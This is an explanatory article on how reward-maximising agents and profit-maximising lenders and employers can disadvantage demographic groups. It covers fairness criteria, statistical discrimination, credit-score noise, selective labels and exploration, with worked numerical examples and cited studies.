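# How maximising reward alone can disadvantage groups: mechanisms and remedies in sequential decisions

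## What does a reward-maximising agent optimise, and when is its policy biased?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent makes a long series of decisions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. Many institutions make similar series of decisions. A lender approves or refuses applicants every week, an employer chooses people to interview, and each choice affects what the institution knows and whom it encounters later. An agent that learns only to maximise total reward can treat demographic groups very differently, even if nobody intended this and the agent has no data on which group a person belongs to.

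Reuel and Ma (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the risk of unfairness to the usual set-up, in which an agent maximises one long-run quantity, such as output, points in a game or stock-market gains. That quantity may not reflect how groups or individuals fare. Researchers commonly evaluate an agent by its regret, the gap between its performance and the best possible performance. Gajane, Saxena and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning*, observe that one can easily construct an agent with optimal regret but unacceptable results on fairness.

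### A bank as a Markov decision process

The standard model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Its main parts are states, actions, rewards, and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include everything about the past that matters for the future. Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Fairness with Dynamics*, modelled a bank's decisions on loan applicants as an MDP.

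The state is what the bank knows about an applicant. The bank cannot see the applicant's true probability of repaying, so it keeps two numbers, α and β, which work like running tallies of repayments and defaults (formally, they define a Beta distribution). The estimated probability of repayment is q = α/(α+β). In practice, a credit score serves as this estimate. The state also includes the applicant's group, z, which is either majority or minority.

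The bank can offer a loan (a = 1) or refuse one (a = 0). A repayment adds one to α, and a default adds one to β. Wen and colleagues also let a refusal add an amount τ to β, because a refused applicant may turn to more expensive credit and grow poorer.

The reward is the number that the bank receives after each decision. If it lends one unit at interest rate I, it gains I when the borrower repays and loses the whole unit when the borrower defaults, so the expected reward of a loan is

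$$r = qI - (1-q),$$

and the reward of a refusal is zero. At 25 per cent interest, an applicant with q = 0.9 brings an expected profit of 0.125 per unit lent, and an applicant with q = 0.7 an expected loss of the same size. Wen and colleagues also subtract a penalty for risk, proportional to the standard deviation of the profit; the examples here leave it out.

A policy, written π, maps what the agent sees to an action or to a set of probabilities over actions. It is group-blind if it does not take z as an input. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards over time, usually discounted. Discounting multiplies a reward that arrives n steps ahead by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

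Discounting can determine who gets a loan. An applicant with three repayments and one default on the tally has q = 0.75. At an interest rate of 30 per cent, the first loan loses 0.025 in expectation. If the borrower repays it, the tally becomes four to one, q rises to 0.8, and a second loan earns 0.04 in expectation. The chance of reaching the second loan is 75 per cent, so it is worth 0.03 before discounting. With γ = 0.9, its present value is 0.027, which exceeds the loss on the first loan, so a bank that looks two loans ahead will lend. With γ = 0.8, its present value is only 0.024, which doesn't cover the loss, so the bank will refuse.

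### What the objective leaves out

Written out in full, the quantity that the bank's agent maximises is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, a_t\,\big(q_t I - (1-q_t)\big)\Big].$$

Every term in the sum is the bank's money. Sorting the applicants by group makes the omission easier to see. If w is a group's share of the applicants, then

$$J(\pi) = w_{\text{maj}}\,J_{\text{maj}}(\pi) + w_{\text{min}}\,J_{\text{min}}(\pi),$$

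and each group enters only through the profit that its members bring in. The formula contains no count of how many people in a group received loans and no record of what became of those whom the bank refused. It follows that an agent maximising J will accept any gap between the groups, however wide, in exchange for any gain in profit, however small. Where two policies earn exactly the same, it has no reason to choose the more even one.

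To describe how applicants fare, we need a second number, separate from the reward to the decision-maker. Wen and colleagues use ρ(s, a), the value of a decision to the person decided about. In their bank example, ρ is 1 when the applicant receives an offer and 0 otherwise. They call ρ the "agent reward", but "individual outcome" is clearer because "agent" in this field usually means the decision-maker, here the bank.

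Defining ρ requires judgement, and the same policy may appear biased under one definition but not another. If ρ is 1 for every loan, a loan that ends in default counts as a benefit, even though the borrower may be left with debts and a worse credit record. Because ρ can depend on the state as well as the action, a designer could instead assign a low or even negative value to loans made to people who are unlikely to repay.

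### Two fairness criteria, at one moment and over time

Demographic parity requires that selection rates, the shares of each group that receive the favourable decision, be equal:

$$P(a=1 \mid z=\text{maj}) = P(a=1 \mid z=\text{min}).$$

Equal opportunity makes the same demand only for the people who would succeed. With y = 1 for an applicant who would repay,

$$P(a=1 \mid y=1,\, z=\text{maj}) = P(a=1 \mid y=1,\, z=\text{min}).$$

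Wen and colleagues credit the first criterion to Calders and colleagues (2009) and the second to Hardt and colleagues (2016).

The same set of loans can satisfy equal opportunity and violate demographic parity. Suppose 100 people apply from each group, and 80 of the majority applicants would repay but only 50 of the minority applicants would. In both groups, the bank lends to 90 per cent of those who would repay and 40 per cent of those who would not. Equal opportunity holds, but the selection rates are 80 per cent for the majority (72 good loans and 8 bad) and 65 per cent for the minority (45 good and 20 bad), so demographic parity fails by 15 points. If the bank closes that gap by making 15 more loans to minority applicants, at least ten will end in default, because only five minority applicants who would repay are still without a loan.

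Both criteria compare groups, and neither sets a floor. A bank that refuses everybody satisfies them perfectly.

In a sequential problem one must also decide when to compare. Per-step fairness applies the criterion at every decision. Long-term fairness adds up individual outcomes over the whole horizon and compares the totals. The long-term version of demographic parity in *Fairness with Dynamics* amounts to

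$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \rho(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\, z=\text{maj}\Big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \rho(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\, z=\text{min}\Big],$$

apart from a constant factor that turns each total into an average. In practice one allows a tolerance ε and asks only that the two averages differ by no more than that.

Parity at every step guarantees parity of the totals, but the totals can match without it. Suppose a bank lends to 80 per cent of the majority and 40 per cent of the minority in the first year, then swaps the rates in the second. The gap is 40 percentage points each year, but with γ = 0.9 the discounted totals are 1.16 and 1.12 loans per person, close enough to pass a modest tolerance. They differ slightly because the definition applies the bank's γ to the applicants' outcomes too, which lowers the total for the group that waits. Whether this lending pattern is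 acceptable depends on how a year without credit affects a family, which the totals reflect only if ρ includes it.

The long-term version of equal opportunity compares only people who start out qualified. Using the starting state matters when refusals do damage. If a borrower was creditworthy at the outset but repeated refusals then impoverished them, the comparison still includes them. A per-step check counts only people who would repay today, so it would exclude this borrower and might find no bias.

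### Three meanings of "bias"

People who call a policy biased may mean that outcomes differ between groups, that they differ without good reason, or that the difference breaks the law. Much confusion comes from switching between these meanings.

Below, "gap" means only the measured difference in outcomes between groups, given a choice of ρ, groups and time span. A gap does not by itself show that a policy is biased. In the lending example above, the 15-point gap in selection rates arose from a screening process that worked equally well for both groups by one reasonable test.

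Whether a gap is justified is a matter of argument, and the argument turns on what may count as a reason. Jabbari and colleagues (2017) proposed a definition for reinforcement learning that admits a single reason, long-term reward. As Reuel and Ma report it, an algorithm may choose one action with higher probability than another only if

$$Q^*(s,a) > Q^*(s,a'),$$

where Q* is the expected return from taking the action and behaving optimally from then on. The rule has real force while an agent is still learning, since it forbids favouring an option before the evidence shows that the option is better. Once the agent knows its environment the rule no longer restrains it: Wen and colleagues point out that under this definition the optimal policy is always fair. The reward-maximising bank is then fair by construction, whatever its selection rates, and the same bank may fail demographic parity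 badly. Anyone who holds that a single profit-maximising cutoff for all applicants is fair in itself reasons along similar lines. The opposing view is that the bank's reward is the bank's concern, and that an applicant is owed a justification in terms of something else, such as her own ability to repay or how she came to be a poor risk.

A large gap between groups can be lawful, and a small one can be illegal if the decision-maker produced it by using race. Gajane and colleagues define societal bias as unfavourable treatment of people because they belong to a group defined by a protected attribute, such as race, gender or age, and note that international legislation prohibits discrimination on those grounds. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, some legal systems also restrict rules that ignore the attribute but disadvantage one group more than others.

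### Prejudice, and discrimination without it

Gary Becker's economic theory of discrimination, set out in a 1957 book, starts from prejudice. His encyclopedia article *Discrimination, Economic* defines a taste for discrimination as a willingness to give up income to avoid employing, working with or buying from members of some group, and measures its strength by the amount a person would give up. Becker argued that this discrimination could not last if everyone maximised money income in competitive markets. Employers would bid for workers who were paid less than they produced, raising those workers' pay until it matched their productivity.

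On that account, handing decisions to a profit-maximising agent should help the disfavoured group, but other people's prejudice can still influence the agent through its reward. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, Becker (1992) judged employees and customers to be far more important sources of market discrimination than employers, and saw no general reason to expect competition to remove it. If customers avoid Black car salesmen, an agent rewarded for sales can learn to hire fewer of them.

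*The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (Phelps, 1972) models discrimination without prejudice. The employer wants only the highest expected profit. She cannot observe how well qualified an applicant is, only a test score that measures qualification with error, and finding out more costs too much. If she believes that one group is less qualified on average, she will use skin colour or sex as a proxy for the information she lacks. Phelps compared her to a traveller in a strange town who always dines outside the hotel because hotel restaurants are usually worse. The traveller's rule is rational, but he will sometimes miss a better dinner at the hotel.

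The calculation is a weighted average. In the notation of Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, the employer who sees a score θ from a member of group j predicts a skill of

$$\mathbb{E}(q\mid\theta) = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sigma_j^2+\sigma_{\varepsilon j}^2}\,\theta + \frac{\sigma_{\varepsilon j}^2}{\sigma_j^2+\sigma_{\varepsilon j}^2}\,\mu_j,$$

where q now stands for skill, μ for the group's average skill, σ² for the spread of skill within the group, and σ²_ε for the noise in the test. The noisier the test, the more the group average counts. If noise and spread are equal, the weights are one half each. Two applicants who both score 70, from groups with averages of 60 and 50, then receive predictions of 65 and 60.

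By one standard in economics, which Fang and Moro set out, this difference in pay is not unjustified. Economic discrimination means unequal pay for equal expected productivity, and this employer pays everyone exactly what she expects them to produce. But two workers with the same true skill, one from each group, will have the same scores on average, and in the example the one from the lower-scoring group still earns five points less solely because of her group. Becker's encyclopedia article opens with a looser definition, earnings below what a person's abilities warrant, and by that definition an able worker from the lower-scoring group has grounds for complaint. Phelps wrote that "discrimination is no less damaging to its victims for being statistical," and he thought it no less important for social policy to counter.

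Phelps took the difference between groups as given. Kenneth Arrow's *The Theory of Discrimination* (working paper 1971, published 1973) showed how a difference could arise between groups that begin identical. In Fang and Moro's account of the argument, employers can see race for free, must pay to find out whether a worker is skilled, and have a prior belief about how common skill is in each group. Suppose a skilled worker produces 100 and a test costs 10. If half of a group is skilled, an employer spends 20 on tests for each skilled worker found, and competition pushes the skilled wage to 80. If she believes that only a fifth of another group is skilled, she expects to spend 50 on tests per skilled worker, and the wage is 50. Fewer people will pay for training that leads to a wage of 50 than to one of 80. If only a fifth of the second group trains as a result, the employer's belief has caused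 the skill shortage that makes it correct.

Becker's theory predicts that an employer who cares more about profit will discriminate less, while Phelps and Arrow's predicts no change, because treating the groups differently was already the profitable choice. *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination* (Echenique and Li, 2022) extends Phelps and Arrow's theory to an employer who chooses what information to gather. When information is costly, the employer may rationally gather the kind that favours the majority, which discourages the minority from investing in skills. Under some conditions, the discriminatory outcome is the most profitable one for the employer.

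Hiding the group from the decision-maker removes one part of the problem. Phelps mentions the Boston Symphony Orchestra, which auditioned candidates behind an opaque screen, and works out the case of an employer who cannot see skin colour. The employer must use one prediction line for everybody, so applicants with equal scores receive equal predictions. But if one group's scores run lower, fewer of its members will score above any given cutoff.

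## Why does a lender that maximises profit approve fewer people from one group?

### The break-even cutoff

A lender that judges each loan on its own needs only two amounts of money to set its cutoff: the gain G when a borrower repays and the loss L when a borrower defaults. The expected profit on an applicant who repays with probability q, qG − (1 − q)L, is zero at the break-even cutoff,

$$q^* = \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

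If a repaid loan earns 10 and a default loses 50, one default cancels the earnings from five repaid loans. The lender breaks even when five borrowers in six repay, so the cutoff probability of repayment is 50/60, or 0.833.

The formula contains nothing about the applicants, so whatever the spread of scores in a group, the lender earns most by approving everyone above q* and refusing everyone below it. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) note in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* that a bank without fairness requirements can use the same threshold for both groups in their model.

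Treating applicants equally in this way can still produce very unequal results. Suppose each applicant receives one of three scores, and two groups, A and B, differ only in how many of their members receive each score.

| Score | Chance of repayment | Expected profit per loan | Share of group A | Share of group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.70 | −8 | 50% | 20% |
| Middle | 0.85 | 1 | 30% | 30% |
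| High | 0.95 | 7 | 20% | 50% |

The lender approves the middle and high scorers, who make up 50 per cent of group A and 80 per cent of group B. Among people who would repay, the gap is nearly as wide. Of every 100 applicants from group A, 79.5 on average would repay, and 44.5 of them receive loans, or 56 per cent. In group B, 87 would repay and 73 of them receive loans, or 84 per cent. The lender therefore violates both demographic parity and equal opportunity.

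The groups' repayment rates differ by only 7.5 percentage points, yet their approval rates differ by 30. With a cutoff, a small difference in repayment probability can decide whether an applicant is approved, so the size of the approval gap depends on where the cutoff falls. If the lender lost 20 on each default, the cutoff would drop to 0.667 and everybody would be approved. If it lost 100, the cutoff would rise to 0.909 and only the high scorers would qualify, who make up 20 per cent of group A and 50 per cent of group B.

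### Why hiding the group changes nothing here

Deleting group membership from the lender's data would not change these figures, because the lender never used it. A middle scorer from group A is exactly as likely to repay as one from group B, so once the lender knows the score, knowing the group doesn't help predict repayment. The groups differ only in how many people have each score.

Deleting the scores too would force the lender to treat every applicant as average. With groups of equal size, the average applicant repays with probability 0.8325, just under the cutoff, so the lender would refuse everyone and both groups would have an approval rate of zero.

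Hiding the group matters when the same score goes with different risks in different groups. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives an example from Broward County, Florida, using COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Women with a score of seven reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60 per cent of the time. Women who scored seven reoffended about as often as men who scored five. A court that applied the same COMPAS cutoff to both sexes would detain some women while releasing men who posed a greater risk.

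Comparing the default rates of approved borrowers does not reliably show whether a lender has applied a double standard. In the three-score example, the riskiest borrowers approved in each group have the same 0.85 chance of repaying, yet 11 per cent of approved borrowers in group A default, against 8.75 per cent in group B. An auditor who saw only the default rates might conclude that the lender had been more lenient towards group A. Averages over everyone above the cutoff reflect the spread of risk in each group as well as the lender's standard, which economists call the problem of infra-marginality. Testing the standard itself requires looking at the borrowers who only just qualified.

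### When the score is less informative for one group

Groups with identical repayment rates can also have different approval rates. Suppose 80 per cent of applicants repay in each of two new groups. In one, the score divides people into two halves, with repayment probabilities of 0.90 and 0.70. In the other, the score is unrelated to repayment, so the lender's best estimate for every applicant is 0.80. With the cutoff at 0.833, the lender approves half of the first group and nobody in the second.

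The second group may contain the same mix of people as the first. But the lender cannot tell the second group's members apart, so it judges each of them by the group average, which is too low for approval. The employer in Phelps's model does this to a lesser degree, relying more on the group average as the test becomes noisier.

Noise can also raise a group's approvals. If the lender loses 30 instead of 50 on each default, the cutoff falls to 0.75, below the shared average of 0.80, so the lender approves everyone in the group with the useless score and still only half of the other group. Noise pulls estimates towards the group's average, so it raises approvals when that average is above the cutoff and lowers them when it is below. The extra approvals may not be a benefit, though, because 20 of every 100 applicants in the group with the useless score default, compared with 5 in the other group.

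In this case, hiding the group from the lender would close the approval gap. If the cutoff is again 0.833, the groups are equally large, and the useless score is equally likely to be high or low, then high scorers overall repay 85 per cent of the time and low scorers 75 per cent. A lender that cannot see the group therefore approves the high scorers, who make up half of each group. But its profit falls by half, and approval in the group with the useless score now depends on chance. In practice, a lender can often see why a score is unreliable, for example because the applicant's credit file lists a single account. It can then discount the score without knowing the applicant's race.

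### Noise in American credit scores

Blattner and Nelson (*How Costly is Noise?*, 2021) measured this kind of inequality in the American mortgage market. They linked the credit bureau TransUnion's records for 50 million anonymised consumers, covering 2009 to 2017, to property records and marketing data. They inferred minority status from names and addresses, and classed the bottom quarter of applicants by estimated income as low-income.

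Lending data don't show whether rejected applicants would have defaulted on a mortgage. Blattner and Nelson therefore checked whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, in the two years after they applied. They then tested how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, had predicted these missed payments.

The main measure was the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen person who won't default as safer than a randomly chosen person who will. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 7 per cent lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9 per cent lower for low-income applicants than for those with higher incomes.

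The scoring formula was one possible cause of the difference in accuracy, since American law bars lenders from using race in it and most people in the training data belong to the majority. Blattner and Nelson tested this by building their own models from the records of 364,979 applicants, with up to 219 variables. They trained separate models for each group, and in another test gave the groups equal weight. Neither change had any real effect on the difference.

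Differences in the length, variety and default history of credit files explained much more, accounting for 46 to 53 per cent of the accuracy gap. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts on file and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority consumers were about twice as likely to have only one or two. The rest of the gap was concentrated among people who had never defaulted. Adding records of payday loans, which ordinary credit bureaus often miss, did not reduce it. Blattner and Nelson found some suggestive evidence for another explanation, that less stable incomes make a first default harder to predict.

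Estimating how the noise affected approvals required a measure of how risky the borrowers at the margin were. The study obtained one from lending around Community Reinvestment Act examinations, in which regulators periodically check whether banks meet the credit needs of their local communities. Banks lend more freely just before an examination, so the borrowers who receive the additional loans are those near the cutoff. Among refinancing loans, 6.9 per cent of marginal minority borrowers defaulted, against 6.3 per cent of marginal majority borrowers. These similar rates suggest that lenders applied roughly the same standard to both groups.

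Lenders approved about 35 per cent of minority applicants and more than 50 per cent of other applicants. Blattner and Nelson estimated that the noise in minority applicants' scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times that of the noise in other applicants' scores. In a simulation, they made the scores equally precise and left the applicants' actual risk unchanged. The minority approval rate rose by 8 percentage points, which closed about half of the gap. Nearly half of the increase came from fewer refusals of people whom a fully informed lender would have approved.

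Low-income applicants gained only 0.8 points from the same experiment. Better scores exposed risky applicants whom lenders had approved by mistake, which offset much of the gain. This estimate is less certain because the examinations had a weaker effect on lending to low-income borrowers. All these simulated figures assume perfectly competitive lenders and ignore changes in individual borrowers' interest rates. They show how much noise could matter in such a market, but no one has yet observed a market without this noise.

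### Do more accurate models narrow the gap?

A lender can also improve its predictions by using a more flexible model on the same applicant data, though this may help some groups more than others. The new predictions spread further above and below the average, which stays the same, so some applicants look safer than before and others look riskier. Which groups gain depends on whose risk the older model had overestimated or underestimated.

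Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2020), in *Predictably Unequal?*, studied this with 9.4 million American mortgages issued between 2009 and 2013. They predicted serious delinquency within three years, first with a logit, a conventional statistical formula, and then with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Neither model used race in the main comparison. The random forest predicted modestly better (AUC 0.863 against 0.857).

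The gains went disproportionately to groups that were already better off. Summarising an earlier draft on the economic research website VoxEU, the researchers reported that the newer model rated about 65 per cent of white non-Hispanic and Asian borrowers as less risky than the older model had, compared with about 50 per cent of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

Fuster and colleagues next simulated a competitive market in which lenders could refuse applicants or charge them different interest rates. The table shows the results for four groups, with rates in percentage points above or below the market average.

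| Group | Accepted, logit | Accepted, random forest | Relative rate, logit | Relative rate, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92.4% | 93.3% | −0.108 | −0.123 |
| White non-Hispanic | 90.3% | 91.1% | −0.083 | −0.090 |
| White Hispanic | 85.6% | 86.4% | −0.031 | −0.008 |
| Black | 77.7% | 79.3% | 0.022 | 0.060 |

Under the new model, acceptance rose in every group. It rose most among Black applicants, which narrowed the acceptance gap between Black and white non-Hispanic applicants from 12.6 to 11.8 points. But the gap in interest rates widened from 0.105 to 0.150 percentage points. A regulator who checked only one of these gaps would miss that the other moved in the opposite direction.

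In the 2022 published version of their paper, Fuster and colleagues attribute the wider disparities primarily to the random forest's greater flexibility in using legitimate variables such as income and credit history. To test whether the random forest had worked out applicants' race from other variables, they added race directly to the logit. This produced less than 8 per cent of the improvement in accuracy that came from switching to a random forest without race. Their data cover only people who had already obtained mortgages, so the results for applicants whom lenders would have turned away rest on extrapolation.

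A more recent comparison found that accuracy and disparity in approvals rose together. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, used 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2 per cent of borrowers defaulted within a year. All the models excluded sensitive attributes. Under a simple logistic regression with an AUC of 0.734, the selection rate of the disadvantaged group was 67 per cent of the other applicants' rate. A neural network raised the AUC to 0.792, and the ratio fell to 58 per cent. (In the three-score example, the ratio is 62.5 per cent.)

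Alcarva's study covers a single lender, so the size of the effect may differ at others. It also shows that the lender could have used modern methods without the wider disparity. Reweighing, which changes how much each past case counts in training, raised the ratio to 85 per cent and lowered AUC by 1.1 points. Pricing may partly explain the contrast with the American simulation. Lenders who can charge risky applicants more have less need to refuse them, and the disparity then appears in interest rates.

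### The case for one cutoff

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that gaps like these do not show that a decision rule is unfair. They say it is often best to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then treat equally risky people alike. The lender in the three-score example does this. It approves every applicant with a 0.85 chance of repaying and rejects every applicant with a 0.70 chance, whichever group they come from. It also gives up no profit to avoid lending to a group, so it shows no taste for discrimination in Becker's sense.

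Closing the gap means abandoning that standard, and this can hurt group B without helping group A. Suppose a regulator requires equal selection rates and the lender still maximises profit. The lender could raise group A's rate to 80 per cent by lending to 30 low scorers in every 100 of its applicants, at an expected loss of 8 per loan. Or it could lower group B's rate to 50 per cent by refusing 30 middle scorers in every 100, which costs only 1 per loan. If the groups are equally large, the lender will cut group B. Nobody in group A gains, and 30 per cent of group B lose loans that most of them would have repaid. Lending more to group A is cheaper only when that group makes up less than a ninth of all applicants, and three in ten of the additional loans then end in default.

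Corbett-Davies and Goel make the same argument with real data on defendants awaiting trial in Broward County. In their account, a court should detain someone when the risk of a violent crime exceeds the harm of detention divided by the benefit of preventing the crime. They suppose that society would detain four people to prevent one such crime, which puts the threshold at 25 per cent. Of the defendants in the data, 21 per cent of Black defendants and 12 per cent of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences, so a single threshold produces a higher false positive rate for Black defendants, meaning that it detains a larger share of those who would not have reoffended.

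Equalising it takes two thresholds. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) points out that the group with the lower rate of reoffending must get the lower one. In Broward County the best available pair is 17 per cent for white defendants and 31 per cent for Black defendants. (Corbett-Davies and Goel give these figures for the opposite groups, but they then say that white defendants face too strict a threshold, which fits only this order.) Courts would then detain white defendants who pose little danger and release Black defendants who pose more. Since much violent crime takes place within communities, Black residents would bear much of the harm.

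A court could also equalise false positive rates by making its predictions worse. When Corbett-Davies and Goel blurred the risk scores of Black defendants, the rates became equal once the AUC for that group had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than chance. At that point, the court would be choosing which Black defendants to detain largely by chance instead of detaining the riskiest.

### What the argument assumes

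These examples are a strong reason not to treat equal error rates as a goal in themselves, but a weaker reason for choosing the particular cutoff that a profit-maximising lender uses. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) calls the idea "single-threshold fairness" and notes that its appeal depends on earlier design choices and on the score closely approximating the true probability of success.

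One of those choices is whose gains and losses to count. The cutoff of 0.833 counts only the lender's. Suppose that a repaid loan is also worth 30 to the borrower and that a default costs the borrower 20. The combined gain is then 40 and the combined loss 70, and the cutoff falls to 0.636. Every applicant in both groups now qualifies, so the approval gap disappears even though the rule is still a single cutoff. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge in a footnote that the best threshold for a bank may differ from the best one for society, so their argument from social welfare does not automatically extend to a bank that considers only its profits.

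The quality of the lender's information matters just as much. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that judges applicants only by neighbourhood. Black and white residents of the same neighbourhood default equally often, so the scores are accurate on average for both groups. But if Black applicants tend to live where defaults are common, the bank can use those scores to refuse nearly all of them, including many with good incomes and clean records. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying credit to whole districts. Corbett-Davies and Goel condemn the bank because it ignores information it has and loses profit by doing so.

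Suppose another bank has studied everything in a thin credit file and still cannot tell a good risk from a bad one. It refuses the same creditworthy applicant, but it has ignored no information and lost no profit. By the standard of a single cutoff, it has done nothing wrong. Yet the applicant fares about the same at either bank, and this case makes the single-cutoff view hardest to accept as a complete account of fairness.

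### Past disadvantage and missing information

Critics also object that the scores reflect past disadvantage. A family that was poor or shut out of home ownership a generation ago has less to fall back on today, so its members may actually be more likely to default. Writing about reoffending, Corbett-Davies and Goel attribute group differences to past social and economic discrimination, but they deny that this makes the estimates inaccurate, and they think it misleading to call an algorithm unfair for detecting a real pattern.

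That is a reason not to alter the estimates, but it doesn't settle how to use them. One can agree that group A's low scorers repay 70 per cent of the time and still ask who should bear the consequences of the history behind that number. Under a single cutoff, the applicants bear them. Lower cutoffs would shift some of the burden to the lender, or to taxpayers if the state covered the losses, though some of the new borrowers would default and be worse off.

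The two sides partly agree on this point. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that different lending standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run, because today's loans affect later scores. They also say that different thresholds may be reasonable when the costs of a decision differ between groups or when a lender has too little capital for everyone who qualifies. But they oppose deriving the thresholds from a formula for parity.

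The later version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) goes further and argues that designers should weigh consequences openly. In its example of college admissions, several popular fairness criteria produce a class that is both less diverse and less well prepared than the college could have admitted by pursuing those two aims directly. Corbett-Davies and colleagues treat the choice of a decision rule as a matter of policy, in which a single cutoff must be justified by its results.

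Improving the information avoids part of this dispute because it can raise approvals without giving any group a more lenient standard. Blattner and Nelson's 8-point gain for minority applicants came about this way. Their results also suggest that facts beyond the credit score help, such as the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. When the simulated lenders relied on credit scores alone, the gap in mistaken refusals widened. But equally precise information across groups still left about half of the approval gap and did very little for low-income applicants.

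Profit gives a lender some reason to collect better data, though often too little. Take again the group whose scores are useless and whose members repay 80 per cent of the time. If the lender could sort them into halves with repayment probabilities of 0.90 and 0.70, it would lend only to the first half, making 50 loans per 100 applicants at an expected profit of 4 each. It would therefore pay up to 2 per applicant for the data. If the data cost 3, it will continue to refuse the whole group, even though 45 of every 100 would have received a loan and repaid it. The lender does not consider what the loan is worth to those 45 people. Blattner and Nelson conclude that better scoring methods may not be enough and that people may need more opportunities to build a credit record, which is difficult for someone refused because of a thin file.

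## What happens when the agent learns only from the people it selects?

A lender finds out whether a borrower repays only by making the loan. Such data have selective labels, meaning that the result, or "label", exists only for the people the decision-maker selected. Employers likewise lack results for applicants they never interviewed, and courts for defendants they never released. The lender's own decisions determine whose results are missing, whereas noise in a credit score makes the information about a whole group less precise.

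### A self-confirming error

Suppose a lender estimates that applicants in one group repay with probability 0.80, but the true probability is 0.88. It gains 10 on a repaid loan and loses 50 on a default, so its cutoff is again 0.833. It expects a loan to this group to bring 0.80 × 10 − 0.20 × 50 = −2, so it refuses everyone in the group. Each loan would actually bring an average of 0.88 × 10 − 0.12 × 50 = 2.8, which the lender gives up with every refusal. Because it makes no loans to the group, it sees no repayments that could correct its estimate.

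An unprejudiced lender can come to the false belief by chance. Suppose the lender makes ten trial loans to a group that repays 88 per cent of the time. About one time in three, two or more of the ten borrowers will default, and the lender will see a repayment rate of 80 per cent or less and stop lending to the group for good. After 100 trial loans, the chance of a result below the cutoff is less than one in ten, so the risk is greater for a group that the lender knows from only a few loans.

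Unlike an underestimate, an overestimate does not last. A lender that believes the repayment rate is 0.88 when it is really 0.80 will lend, see more defaults than it expected and lower its estimate.

The "group" can be any set of applicants the lender can tell apart from the rest, such as people with a single account on file, so hiding race and sex from the lender does not prevent the error.

### What a trial loan is worth

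The remedy is exploration, which means taking an action that looks worse now to learn whether it really is. Here the lender expects to lose 2 on each trial loan. If it is certain that the rate is 0.80, it has nothing to learn and no reason to make the loans. But suppose it thinks that rates of 0.72 and 0.88 are equally likely, which also averages 0.80, and that 100 loans would show which is correct. The trial then has an expected cost of 200. There is an even chance that the rate is 0.88 and each later loan earns 2.8 on average. Ignoring discounting, the trial recovers its expected cost if at least 143 more applicants will come from the group.

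Group size therefore matters. A lender that expects 1,000 more applicants from one group and 100 from another will run the trial in the larger group and refuse everyone in the smaller one, even if it is equally unsure about both. Even an agent that plans perfectly to maximise its return will explore less among minorities, because it has fewer future loans from which to recover the cost.

Many algorithms replace this calculation with an exploration bonus, an amount added to the estimate that is large when data are scarce and shrinks as they accumulate. Suppose the lender's tally for the group is eight repayments and two defaults, which gives an estimate of 0.80 with a standard deviation of about 0.12. A lender that adds one standard deviation gets 0.92, well above the cutoff of 0.833, and makes the loan. If borrowers go on to repay 88 per cent of the time, the estimate rises above the cutoff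 and the lender no longer needs the bonus. If they repay only 80 per cent of the time, the bonus becomes too small to lift the estimate above the cutoff once the tally passes about 140, and lending stops. By then the lender has made a little over 130 trial loans at an expected loss of 2 each, a limited loss that guards against wrongly refusing the group indefinitely.

### Exploration in hiring

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested such a bonus on records of 88,666 job applications to a Fortune 500 company. The applications were submitted between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs in fields such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95 per cent of applicants on the résumé alone, and one interview in ten led to a hire. The study measures an applicant's quality by the chance that the firm would hire them if it interviewed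 them.

Li and colleagues compared the recruiters' choices with those of two algorithms. Both started from the results of applicants interviewed in 2016 and 2017, chose among the applicants who came later, and updated their estimates after every 100 applications. The supervised-learning algorithm chose the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The other algorithm, known as upper confidence bound or UCB, gave each applicant the score

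$$s(x) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}[Y\mid x] + 1.96\,\sqrt{(x-\bar{x})^{\top} V^{-1} (x-\bar{x})}.$$

The first term is the predicted chance of a hire for someone with characteristics x, and the second is the exploration bonus. The bonus grows as x moves away from the average applicant, x̄, especially in characteristics that vary little in the training data, as measured by V.

| | Recruiters | Supervised learning | UCB |
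|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of those selected | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Estimated share hired after interview | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13 per cent of applicants. The supervised learning algorithm, which chose the candidates it rated highest, cut their share of interviews by more than half. The algorithm with a bonus selected nearly six times as many of them as supervised learning did, but its estimated hiring rate was five points lower. Both algorithms had far higher estimated hiring rates than the recruiters.

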